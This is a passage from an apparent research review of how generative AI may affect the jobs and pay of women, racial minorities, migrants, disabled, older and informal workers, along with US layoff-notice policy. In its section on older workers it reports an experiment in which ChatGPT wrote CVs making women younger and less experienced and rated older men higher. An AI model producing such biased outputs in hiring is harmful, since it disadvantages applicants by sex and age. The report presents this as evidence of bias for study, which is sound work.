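Manning and Aguirre weighted the index's components equally for simplicity. Clerical workers remained the vulnerable group when they tried other components and other ways of combining them, so the result is unlikely to depend on one arbitrary choice. However, they did not fit the index to what happened to people after they lost their jobs, so these checks don't show that displaced workers from low-scoring occupations do worse than those from high-scoring ones.

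Some of the research they review also raises doubts about individual ingredients. Savings help people avoid hardship, but there is less evidence that they lead to better jobs. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer without noticeably raising their next wage. Educated workers may also lose more pay. In another study, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, while high-school dropouts lost 3%. The marketing manager could therefore take a larger pay cut than the secretary and still be less likely to miss a rent payment.

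The estimated number of vulnerable workers varies more than the kinds of jobs they hold. Receptionists score 30 for capacity, just above the cut-off, so the 6.1 million excludes nearly a million of them. Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers in another version of the study, a chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI* that covers 300 occupations. A single large occupation can make a difference of about this size, since the total would drop by 2.5 million if general office clerks, who score 22, moved above the cut-off. In both versions, most of the vulnerable workers are in clerical and administrative jobs.

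The most serious limitation is that the evidence behind the ingredients comes mainly from local events, such as a plant closing while similar employers elsewhere kept hiring. AI could affect many related office jobs at once. The skills measure counts an occupation as a possible destination according to its size and projected growth, regardless of its exposure to AI, so it may overstate how easily a secretary could move, since much similar work is also exposed. Manning and Aguirre point out that jobs with little exposure could suffer too. If many displaced clerks went into childcare, for example, they could worsen the prospects of people already working there.

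The index may also understate the risk to young workers. Its standard version treats a large share of workers over 55 as a weakness but leaves out how many are just starting out. So far, the clearest decline in employment in exposed jobs has been among people aged 22 to 25.

### Unpaid care, part-time hours and local jobs

The index does not measure whether a worker looks after children or elderly relatives. Hyojin Seo and Heejung Chung of King's College London think this is a serious gap in the whole debate. In *When AI Met Gender*, they argue that exposure studies miss much of what makes AI's effects different for women. Their framework is theoretical and based on a review of other research, so some of its claims have more evidence behind them than others.

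Some argue that unpaid care leaves women less time to retrain or learn to use AI. There is good evidence that women have used AI less at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 percentage points across 35 European countries. Women used AI less than men in the same broad occupation, and the difference was concentrated among the most exposed workers. In an earlier Danish survey, women were 20 points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT, and the gap was still 17 points when comparing those in the same workplace with similar tasks. The researchers' best explanation was that more women said they needed training first.

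This fits the argument about time but doesn't show that care is the cause. The gap may also be closing. The European study cites research that found much smaller differences by late 2025, and Goldman and colleagues report that by July 2025 slightly more than half of ChatGPT's users were probably women. That figure covers all use of ChatGPT, most of which is unrelated to work.

Women may also have reason to be cautious about using AI. Seo and Chung describe an experiment in which British evaluators saw identical CVs written with AI's help. The evaluators were twice as likely to question the applicant's competence when they thought the applicant was a woman. Goldman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people rated identical computer code. Believing that the programmer had used AI lowered their opinion of the programmer's competence more than twice as much for women as for men.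 These experiments are good evidence of bias, since only the supposed sex of the worker differs, but they don't show how often women lose jobs or promotions because of it.

Knowing how to use a chatbot does little to protect a clerk's job if her employer buys an AI agent that handles invoices by itself.

Seo and Chung also argue that people undervalue work they see as women's work. They think employers overestimate how easy it is to completely replace jobs that "support" others, such as a secretary's. If so, an employer might automate a secretary's job and discover only later how much of it the software could not do. This is plausible, but exposure scores don't measure how employers make decisions.

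Women are over-represented in what Seo and Chung call "outsider jobs", which include part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig work. In the third part of their argument, they expect employers to cut these jobs before permanent full-time ones when AI can do the work. Exposure scores can't test this either, because a part-time receptionist and a full-time one get the same score. Gardberg and colleagues adjusted their Swedish simulation for part-time work and changes in hours, and their conclusion about the pay gap held, but they modelled wages and did not examine whose jobs employers cut.

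*A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) covers six economies at different income levels. It found that in occupations where AI is more likely to replace people, the lowest-paid women more often left the workforce altogether. One reason could be that a low wage may not cover the cost of childcare, but poor health or a lack of other jobs could also explain it. The finding doesn't show that AI pushed these women out.

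The vulnerable occupations are spread fairly evenly across the United States, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of jobs in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. If one of these large employers automated its office work, many people with similar skills would be looking for work in the same small city, which would make it harder for a woman who lost her job there to find another.

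Care responsibilities could make the local job market even smaller. A secretary who has to collect a child from school at three can consider only jobs with short enough hours and a short enough journey. The index doesn't account for these limits, because it measures density over a whole urban area, as if every worker could take a job anywhere in it.

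## What has happened to women's employment and pay

Women hold more of the jobs that generative AI could take over than men do. If this exposure were already causing large-scale job losses, women's employment should be falling behind men's. American data up to mid-2026 partly support this prediction. In occupations highly exposed to AI, men's employment has grown faster than women's, and women without a degree have lost ground. But women now hold more payroll jobs than men.

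### Growth in exposed occupations

The fullest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, used the Current Population Survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with employment between January 2023 and June 2026. The analysis covers 480 occupations, with exposure scores from 0, for the least exposed occupation, to 3.5. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), an article on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, lists scores including 0.80 for carpenters, 1.14 for home health aides, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.09 for accountants and auditors.

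Smith then estimated how employment growth varied with the score. Adkins (2026) gives the results by education in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*.

| Difference in employment growth for each extra point of exposure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
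| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

Each figure is a slope, which describes the difference between occupations with different scores. Smith's estimates for the two ends of the scale fit the formula

employment as a multiple of its 2017–19 level = a × (1 + s)ˣ

where x is the occupation's score, s is the slope and a is the multiple at a score of 0. For men, a is 0.951 (a fall of 4.9%) and s is 0.063. At the top of the scale this gives 0.951 × 1.063^3.5, or 1.178, a rise of 17.8%. The formula predicts almost no change for male carpenters and a rise of about 15% for male accountants. For women, the predicted change is within 1% of zero at every score. Women's employment therefore grew faster than men's in occupations scoring below about 0.8, and more slowly in the rest.

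The figure of −9.5% for women with a high school diploma or less compares employment growth in occupations one point apart on the exposure scale. It is not the share of these women who lost their jobs. If their employment grew 12% in one occupation, the slope predicts growth of about 1% in an occupation scoring one point higher (1.12 × 0.905 = 1.014). For men and women together, Smith estimates that employment grew 9.3% even in occupations at the top of the scale.

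### Why the slopes do not show that AI was the cause

Women and men without degrees tend to do different jobs, and those jobs were changing for reasons other than generative AI. Many of the women are secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives, jobs that score in the middle or upper part of the scale. Women without degrees also do much of the care work near the bottom. Suppose care jobs grew by 20% because the population was ageing, while clerical jobs, two points higher on the scale, fell by 10% because offices kept buying ordinary software. The women's slope would be about −13% per point (the square root of 0.90/1.20 is 0.87), even if no employer had used generative AI.

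Smith compared men's and women's growth within the same occupation, so a decline in clerical work should also lower the men's slope. The decline probably matters less for men without degrees because so few of them do clerical work. They more often drive trucks, work in construction or move freight, and these jobs have low exposure scores. Only a small share of them benefited from the gains in highly exposed jobs, and when few men hold a job, a small increase can be a large percentage. In an office with 97 women and 3 men, hiring one more man raises men's employment by a third, while hiring one more woman raises women's by about 1%.

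The periods compared also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Smith left out 2020–22, the worst years of the pandemic, but any lasting changes from those years still affect the comparison. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and much office work moved online. ChatGPT came out only a month before the second period began.

Rising education could also explain part of the pattern. If employers replace retiring secretaries with graduates, the number of secretaries without degrees falls even if the total does not. This would look like a loss for women without degrees, although no secretary had lost her job. Comparing two periods before ChatGPT, such as 2010–12 and 2017–19, would be a useful check. If the women's slope was already as steep between those periods, something other than generative AI was producing it.

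Even so, the Pew analysis is good evidence that women without degrees have lost ground in the kinds of office jobs that exposure studies identified as vulnerable, though much weaker evidence of why. Smith writes that it is too early to tell whether AI will bring job losses or job growth in the long run. The slopes for male and female graduates are nearly the same, which counts against the idea that exposure harms women more than men whatever job they do.

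### Young women in the payroll records

In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published ADP payroll figures separately for women and men. Among workers aged 22 to 25, women did worse than men in both the most exposed and the least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Change in employment, ages 22–25 | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 |
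| Least exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 |
| Most exposed fifth, latest year | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 |
| Least exposed fifth, latest year | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 |

After three and a half years at these rates, the most exposed occupations would employ about 85 young women for every 100 they employed in November 2022, and about 91 young men for every 100.

Since 2022, the gap between young women and the young men they trail has been only slightly wider in the jobs most exposed to AI, and in the latest year it was wider in the least exposed jobs. If AI were the main reason for the gap, it should be much wider in the most exposed jobs. The least exposed jobs make up only 6.4% of the sample, so their figures may vary more from year to year. The researchers told Fortune that the gaps are "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Stanford and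 ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*).

Young women are also more likely to work in exposed jobs. About 65% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51% of young men. Lichtenberg attributes most of the gap in employment growth to this difference, but judging by the published rates, it appears to explain the smaller part. If the extra 14.5% of young women had worked in jobs growing by 2.7% a year instead of jobs shrinking by 2.5%, young women's total employment would have grown about 0.8 points a year faster (0.145 × 5.2). Yet women's employment growth trailed men's by 1.4 points a year even in the least exposed jobs, and by 2.0 in the most exposed.

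The Lab draws a narrower conclusion, attributing the AI-related part of the gap mainly to women and men working in different occupations. The rest has no established cause, though Lichtenberg lists industry, education, hours and return-to-office rules as possibilities.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women and men do different work within each exposure group, so a gap within a group does not mean that employers treat women and men in the same job differently. In the most exposed fifth, men more often work in software development or manage information systems. In the least exposed fifth, men concentrate in manual labour and women in cleaning and healthcare. The ADP sample has a larger share of people in exposed jobs than the economy as a whole, especially among women, so it probably overstates young women's losses nationally.

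Pew found that the gap between men and women widened with exposure, while the payroll data show little widening. Unlike the payroll comparison, Pew's figures include older women without degrees and any changes between 2019 and 2022. Both results could be right if much of the widening took place among older clerical workers or before ChatGPT.

### More payroll jobs for women than for men

Women's total employment has meanwhile held up better than men's. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reports that American employers added only 156,000 payroll jobs between February 2025 and February 2026. Women's jobs rose by 298,000, while men's fell by 142,000. Women's total fell in only two of the twelve months. One was October 2025, when official data recorded most of that year's layoffs and resignations from the federal government, where women are nearly half of the civilian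 staff.

In March 2026, women held more payroll jobs than men for only the third time on record (Axios, *It's a woman's economy now*, 2026). By October their lead had lasted eight months, the longest run since 2010 (Mathis, *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?*, 2026). Payroll counts leave out the self-employed, most of whom are men. Weak employment among men also explains much of the lead. Women hold roughly 80 million payroll jobs, so a gain of 298,000 jobs is growth of about 0.4%.

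Women's total employment can grow while their clerical employment shrinks, because most of the growth is in other occupations. The economist Justin Wolfers, whom Mathis quotes, attributes women's lead to the growth of industries that already employed mostly women, above all healthcare. Much healthcare work has a low or middling exposure score, such as 1.14 for home health aides and 1.54 for medical assistants. If a clinic hires two women as medical assistants and replaces a retiring female receptionist with a voice agent, it employs one more woman and one fewer clerical worker.

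A secretary who loses her job may be unable to move into care work because she cannot lift patients or lives where few clinics are hiring. If she moves into home care, surveys count her as employed regardless of what she earns.

### Pay

There is little evidence on whether AI has changed women's pay relative to men's. The main American studies compare the pay of workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, or of workers of different ages, and do not focus on differences between women and men.

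Base pay has hardly differed by exposure to AI in the payroll records, but the gender pay gap could still have changed. If AI has raised bonuses for software developers, most of whom are men, or reduced overtime for receptionists, base pay would not show it.

Edlich and Slok estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 10.7% lower among the lowest-paid quarter of workers in their study, and they found no significant effect on top earners. If that were right, women would probably have lost more than men, because they hold more of the low-paid jobs. But the study's estimate for service workers was implausibly large, so its low-wage result needs support from better data before anyone draws conclusions about women from it.

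The shift towards care work affects pay more directly. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told Axios that more female employment tends to mean lower wages overall, because the jobs women hold pay less on average. The pay gap also long predates generative AI. Arshad (2026) reports in *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* that women earn less than men from the day they graduate and that the gap widens with age. Detecting an AI effect would mean finding a change in that pattern, which would take records that follow the pay of individual women and men in the same occupations.

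### Jobs in AI

Some of the best-paid new work is in AI, and men get most of it. Women made up 26% of US hires into AI occupations in 2025, according to LinkedIn data cited by Adkins. CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* reports from the same research that they made up 50% of hires into other jobs. The typical advertised salary was about $177,000 for AI jobs and about $80,000 for other jobs, and the number of AI job adverts on LinkedIn had doubled since 2023. Women hold an even smaller share of top executive posts in AI leadership, at 13% in AI companies across 27 countries.

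The difference between $177,000 and $80,000 compares engineers with everyone else, so it doesn't measure how much AI skills add to a given person's pay. The 26% figure also doesn't show whether employers turn women down or few women apply. Few displaced clerks will get these jobs, because most require technical training that office work does not provide.

### Using AI at work

Many more people will use AI in an existing job than will be hired to build it, so if AI makes its users more productive, women could lose out by using it less. *From Exposure to Adoption*, which draws on a 2024 survey of about 36,600 European workers, found that 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI at work. The gap widened from 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points after accounting for education and seniority, because women's qualifications should have made them more likely to use it. It was still 4.0 points between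 men and women in the same broad occupation, with similar tasks, industries and workplace sizes.

In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 points more likely than women to use AI, while in the least exposed fifth there was essentially no gap. The survey measured only whether people used AI, not how much they relied on it.

AI use has spread quickly since then, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the gap in basic use was much smaller by late 2025. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, men and women were equally likely to say they used chatbots (Park, *The Gender Gap in AI*, 2026). Pew worded its question differently in 2024, so the wording may explain part of the apparent change. The survey also covers use outside work.

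Men still use AI more often than women. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?*, an October 2026 report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with records of desktop browsing. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. The browsing records showed no significant difference, which suggests that surveys may exaggerate the gap. But among people who did use AI, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it and women 2.9%. The records don't include AI use on phones.

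Employers may be responsible for part of the remaining gap in AI use. In the Harvard survey, employed women were less likely than employed men to report having AI training, mentoring or encouragement at work. Women and men who had this support used AI more, although people who are keen to use AI may also be better at getting support.

Women may also have more doubts about the technology. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed British surveys of about 9,200 people from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. Stephany and Duszynski regard these worries as a reasonable response to harms that AI companies have not resolved, and argue that making AI safer would do more to equalise use than urging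 women to adopt it. Their data can't show that worry keeps women from using AI, since people who use it less may also trust it less.

Women's lower use of AI chatbots had probably done little to reduce their pay by the end of 2024, since even daily use had not raised earnings in the Danish records. The effect would grow if employers began to hire and promote people for their skill with AI, and women who had received less training would then start at a disadvantage.

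## Race, migration, disability, age and informal or outsourced work

Smith found that the gap between men's and women's employment growth in exposed occupations comes largely from workers without a bachelor's degree, so an average for all women describes few of them well. Race, migration status, disability and age divide workers in similar ways, as does having an informal job or doing office work for a company in another country. There is good evidence on race and industrial robots and some on race and AI, but very little on most of the other groups.

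### Race and earlier automation

Lerch estimated that between 1993 and 2014 robots lowered the proportion of non-white Americans who had jobs by 4.5 percentage points, and the proportion of white Americans who had jobs by 1.8 points. He used Acemoglu and Restrepo's method of comparing areas, which makes it less likely that local booms and slumps produced the difference.

In the 2021 version of his study, Lerch found no significant racial difference in factory job losses, although Black and Hispanic workers held more of the manual jobs that robots could do. The racial gap arose in the knock-on job losses in local services, where most of those who lost work and did not find another job were from racial and ethnic minorities. Lerch thinks discrimination may be part of the reason, because differences in the jobs people held do not fully explain the gap.

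Wage data alone would suggest the opposite, because white workers' pay fell while non-white workers' pay stayed about the same, according to the AEA article on Lerch's research. Displaced white workers tended to take lower-paid service jobs, which pulled down their group's average. Displaced non-white workers more often stopped working altogether, so they were no longer counted in the average wage. Lerch's data are snapshots of areas, so he could not follow individuals from job to job.

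Computers may also have held down Black men's pay relative to white men's. The pay gap between Black and white Americans narrowed in the 1960s and 1970s but stopped narrowing after 1980. *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, attributes part of this to the automation of routine work. White men's employment in routine jobs fell significantly, while Black men's rose. This difference in occupations widened the pay gap, especially among the low-paid.

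Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues trace the same problem back to 1900 in *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century*. Black workers in routine jobs were less likely than white workers to move up into analytic work, early in the twentieth century and more recently. So even where new technology created better jobs, Black workers had less chance of getting them. These patterns are weaker evidence about the effects of machines than Lerch's comparison of areas, because schooling, unions and discrimination law also changed over the same decades.

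### Exposure to AI by race

Early measures suggested that Black and Hispanic workers were less exposed to AI than workers overall. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), which used 2022 employment data, found that 13% of Hispanic workers were in the most exposed jobs and 34% in the least exposed, compared with 19% and 23% of all workers. Black workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed, while Asian workers were 6 points more likely to be in the most exposed.

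Pew's researchers used their own judgement of what AI could do to estimate exposure. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns instead used records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do, and white and especially Asian workers were again the most exposed. Exposure rose steeply with education among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian workers, so the lower averages for Black and Hispanic workers probably reflect, in part, the smaller share of them with degrees.

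Low exposure can mean that AI threatens a job less or that it helps the worker less, and these measures do not distinguish between the two. The consulting firm McKinsey tried to separate them in projections to 2035, which Gioino (2026) describes in the Fortune article *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*. McKinsey expects AI and other automation to take over about the same share of work in each racial group, averaging 21% of current hours, but it expects more of those hours to turn into job cuts for some groups than for others.

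| Group | Share of automated hours for which employers would need fewer people | Projected growth in total hours of work, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino workers | 41% | 1.4% |
| Black workers | 40% | 2.1% |
| White workers | 37% | 3.4% |
| Asian workers | 36% | 5.8% |

If the 21% applies equally to each group, automation would displace 8.4% of Black workers' hours (0.21 × 0.40) and 7.8% of white workers'. This 0.6-point difference is about half of the 1.3-point gap in projected growth. The other half would come from Black workers holding fewer of the jobs for which McKinsey expects demand to grow.

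McKinsey attributes the difference in displacement to the kinds of tasks workers do. It expects machines to replace people most often where the work is standardised and easy to check and mistakes do little harm, such as answering a routine question about a bill. Black and Latino workers spend more of their time on such tasks than white workers do. They also do more physical work, which takes up 35% of Black workers' hours and 39% of Latino workers', compared with 26% of white workers'. The projections include robots, which is partly why they look worse for groups less affected by chatbots.

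McKinsey concludes that Black and Latino workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to need an entirely new occupation by 2035. Its *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that about 11 million Americans will need to make such a move, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate and how demand for labour responds. Only about one in seven could move straight into a growing job with little or no retraining. Gioino reports that about 10% of workers earning less than $38,000 a year could do so without a pay cut, compared with almost 40% in the top pay bracket. In these projections, workers' prospects therefore differ far more by pay than by race, though the two overlap.

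### Black women in clerical and public-sector jobs

Black workers' average exposure is low, but Black women are concentrated in vulnerable office jobs. Goldman and colleagues find that in the 15 highly exposed occupations whose workers have the least capacity to adapt, Black women's share of the jobs is more than one and a half times their share of the workforce. White women and Latinas are even more over-represented, at nearly double their workforce shares, so Black women largely share this exposure with other women.

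Black women are more likely than other workers to work for the government, and many lost government jobs in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning Washington think tank, reports in *Black women suffered large employment losses in 2025* that their employment rate fell by 1.4 points to 55.7%, one of the sharpest one-year falls in 25 years. Generative AI is unlikely to have been the main cause. Some of the largest losses were among graduates and public-sector workers, in a year when federal employment fell by 277,000. Black women hold more than 12% of federal jobs, according to S&P Global, which also cites the end of many diversity programmes as a cause of the losses.

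The Economic Policy Institute found that Black women's employment rate was 56.4% in the first quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier, because gains among women without degrees offset further losses among graduates. If AI were already removing clerical jobs fast enough to affect this rate, employment among women without degrees would probably have fallen. Over the same year, Black men's employment rate fell from 60.5% to 58.8%, mainly because of losses among men without degrees.

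### Migrants

Migrants in the United States are, on average, among the workers least exposed to AI. In Pew Research Center's 2022 data, 31% of foreign-born workers held the least exposed jobs and 15% the most exposed. Pew suggests this is because about half of them are Hispanic and because migrants more often work in construction, maintenance and production.

The average for foreign-born workers combines two different groups. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that the pay gap between the most and least exposed workers was especially large among the foreign-born. Migrant software engineers have well-paid, highly exposed jobs, while migrant roofers are paid less and are less exposed. Robots matter more than chatbots for roofers. Lerch points out that migrants with limited English tend to take manual jobs, which robots are better at copying.

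AI can also change a migrant's job without removing it. Platforms such as DoorDash (food delivery) and ShiftMed (nursing shifts) use software to assign work and monitor workers. Goldman and colleagues think such systems may be more common in sectors that depend on immigrant women and women of colour.

Job losses among migrants would also affect their families in their home countries. Money sent home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's national income. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, money sent home from abroad equals about 25% of national income, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the United States. When Murugan and colleagues recalculated countries' exposure to account for these payments, Tajikistan's exposure rose from below average to above average because Russia's economy is highly exposed.

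The calculation probably overstates the risk, since it gives migrants the average exposure of the country they work in. In the United States, at least, their jobs are less exposed than average. Their pay could still fall if displaced clerks began to compete with them for cleaning or care work.

### Disabled workers

AI can help disabled people do jobs that employers had in effect closed to them. Live captions let a deaf employee follow a meeting, and software that reads documents aloud and describes images helps a blind clerk process forms. In the task model, this is augmentation, and it could raise both employment and pay.

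The same employer may also use software that measures how long each person spends working. If the target is 95% of an eight-hour shift, a worker with diabetes whose employer has agreed to four extra ten-minute breaks can reach 92% at most, so the software would mark them as underperforming every day. Goldman and colleagues warn that such systems may discriminate against people with adjustments for disability or pregnancy. They report that the Trump administration has withdrawn guidance on how hiring software could breach disability law, issued by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law.

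There is little evidence on whether AI helps or harms disabled workers more. A disabled receptionist has the same exposure score as any other receptionist, but she may find it harder to get another job. The main payroll studies of AI report results by age and sex, but not by disability. The examples of help and harm show what can happen in a particular workplace, but nobody can yet say how many disabled workers have gained or lost a job because of AI.

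### Older workers

Employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs has held up well so far, unlike employment among beginners. But older workers who lose a job are less likely than younger people to find another, as the research behind Manning and Aguirre's index showed. Older workers were also among those who lost most when Dutch firms automated.

Older workers have less time to benefit from retraining. A $10,000 course that raises pay by $2,500 a year pays for itself in four years, which makes it a good investment for a 35-year-old secretary. A 61-year-old secretary who plans to retire at 65 would only break even, and she would lose money if she had to give up paid work to attend.

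Employers' use of AI in hiring could also make it harder for older women to find new work. In an experiment that Goldman and colleagues describe, researchers asked ChatGPT to write CVs for people with typically male or female names. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and when it rated the CVs, it scored the older men higher. If an employer screened applicants this way, an older woman who had lost a clerical job might do worse than a man of the same age. The experiment tested a general chatbot, so it doesn't measure how often hiring software rejects older women.

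### Call centres and back offices abroad

Companies in rich countries have long sent customer service and bookkeeping to the Philippines and India, where wages are lower. Much of this work is speaking, writing and record-keeping, which generative AI can now do. In a field study cited by Murugan and colleagues, an AI assistant helped agents at a large call centre resolve 15% more issues an hour, with larger gains for newer and less skilled agents.

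That could help or hurt the agents, depending on how much work comes in. A centre with 100 agents and a fixed number of calls would need only 87 of them after a 15% gain (100/1.15). It would still need all 100 if it won 15% more business, for example from companies that still answer their own calls. AI software that handles calls alone is a greater threat, because a client can then cancel the contract and run the software itself.

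In the task model, the displacement effect and the productivity effect occur in the same economy, but outsourcing can put them in different countries. If an American insurer replaces its agents in Manila with a voice agent, the savings go to the insurer and perhaps its customers, and the AI developer collects the fees. The Philippines loses the wages and the agents' spending in local shops. American statistics would miss these job losses because the displacement survey and the layoff notices cover only jobs in the United States.

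Murugan and colleagues write that a large share of the labour force in India and the Philippines depends on call-centre work. This seems too strong for India, where, by their own figures, all office and knowledge work makes up 14% of employment and call centres can therefore account for only a small share. A collapse in outsourcing could severely harm the cities where the industry is concentrated while hardly changing India's national employment figures.

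National averages are also a poor guide to the women in these jobs. Indian women are less exposed to AI than Indian men on average because so many work on farms, but women who answer calls for British banks do very different work.

All of this concerns what AI could do. Murugan and colleagues note that current data are not good enough to compare AI's effects on jobs and wages across many countries.

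### Informal workers and low-income countries

Informal workers such as street vendors, day labourers and domestic workers are less exposed to AI than people with formal jobs, and low-income countries are less exposed than rich ones. Murugan and colleagues applied one set of occupation scores to 141 countries and found the lowest exposure in Burundi (0.14) and the highest in Luxembourg (0.37).

The real difference is probably wider, because the same occupation involves different equipment in different places. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, cannot use an AI agent to manage them. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge whether firms could feasibly automate a meaningful part of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies, with any available technology. The exposed share ran from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.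 When they applied the American ratings to low-income countries instead, an extra 43% of the tasks counted as exposed.

The ratings are a model's estimates, but they pass some outside tests. They predicted firms' level of technology more accurately than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries that Garg and colleagues held back for testing.

In low-income countries, more than half of the tasks exposed to automation would be automated mainly by ordinary software that follows fixed rules, compared with about a quarter in high-income countries. Clerical jobs are exposed even in the poorest economies, and women are more concentrated than men in occupations where machines would replace people.

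Garg and colleagues also found that countries with more informal work had fewer exposed tasks, but that in a larger share of those tasks machines could only replace people, not assist them. This second pattern reverses among countries at the same income level, so poverty probably explains it better than informality does.

Automation in the formal economy can lower informal workers' earnings. In a model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, employees who lose formal jobs to cheaper AI can move freely into informal businesses. These businesses use only labour, and each additional worker adds less than the one before, as when another fruit seller sets up on a street that already has ten. The newcomers therefore tend to push informal earnings down unless customers also spend more at these businesses.

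Some evidence favours the more hopeful case, in which AI complements formal employees and firms hire more of them. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 ILO and World Bank estimate that AI could make 8–14% of jobs in Latin America more productive and put 2–5% at risk of automation. That estimate predates most firms' use of AI agents, which can replace more of a job than a chatbot can.

The model also leaves out much of what makes informality harmful. It assumes that workers move freely between the formal and informal sectors, so both pay the same and no one loses pay by moving. In practice, a bank clerk who becomes a street vendor usually loses some income and may also lose sick pay, a pension and the right to severance. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, where more than two-thirds of workers are informal, many displaced clerks would have few alternatives to informal work.

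### When disadvantages overlap

In the United States, interviewing people to check whether they qualify for public benefits is one of the 15 occupations that combine high exposure to AI with low capacity to adapt. Goldman and colleagues calculate that women of colour hold 46% of these jobs, although they make up less than a fifth of the workforce. Averages can hide the risk to Black women who do this work, since Black workers overall have relatively low exposure to AI and women now hold more payroll jobs than men. As government employees, they also work in a sector where Black women lost many jobs in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI.

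An occupation's score for adaptive capacity may overstate how well a Black woman in that job could cope with losing it. The score uses the typical savings of everyone in the occupation, and Black households in the United States have much less wealth on average than white ones. Two interviewers with the same salary and score could therefore have very different amounts of time to look for a new job.

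Goldman and colleagues' figures imply that about 2.2 million women of colour work in the 15 occupations. Within this group, American Indian women and Latinas are more over-represented in these jobs than Black women are.

Samples soon become too small when researchers report results for narrower groups. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found Black women more exposed to AI than Black men, but the difference was too small, given the sample size, to rule out chance. A survey too small to establish that difference is unlikely to show what happens to Black women over 55 who lose clerical jobs.

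## Policies for displaced workers and whom they leave out

In the United States, help after a job loss mostly goes to people who had steady work and can show why it ended. Many of the workers most at risk from AI do not meet both conditions. A part-time clerk may have earned too little to qualify for unemployment benefits, a freelancer usually has no employer to claim against, and a graduate who has not found a first job has no job loss to claim for. Politicians and economists have proposed many other policies, from taxes on AI to public wealth funds, but few have much evidence behind them.

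### Advance notice and AI disclosure

The WARN Act requires 60 days' warning before a mass layoff, so workers can look for another job while still earning a wage. An employer that gives no warning can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Giving notice therefore costs an employer at most about two months' wages per person, most of which pays for work it would have wanted anyway.

The best evidence that notice helps comes from Sweden, where some workers become entitled to a longer notice period when they turn 55. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues, in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, found that workers with longer notice moved into better-paid jobs than similar workers with shorter notice. But the Swedish workers had months of notice, and most had worked for their employers for many years. Sixty days' notice might do much less for a receptionist, especially if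 other local employers were also automating their front desks.

Three states have added questions about AI to their layoff notices. A year after New York added its question, no employer had mentioned AI in response. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks the state needs to explain what counts and whether an answer is compulsory, because until then "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to state in their notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology. California will require similar disclosure without changing its size thresholds, notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

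Under these laws, employers may find it hard to report honestly how far AI caused a layoff. If an insurer dismisses 200 people after losing customers, and chooses claims clerks because its software can now do much of their work, the layoffs happened because of the lost customers, but the software determined who lost their jobs. A draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require employers to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI whenever it was a "substantial factor", and to describe the AI and any retraining they had offered. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that the draft would protect those who make reasonable estimates in good faith. This protection is sensible because nobody can check the estimates, but it also means that a low estimate would carry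 little risk.

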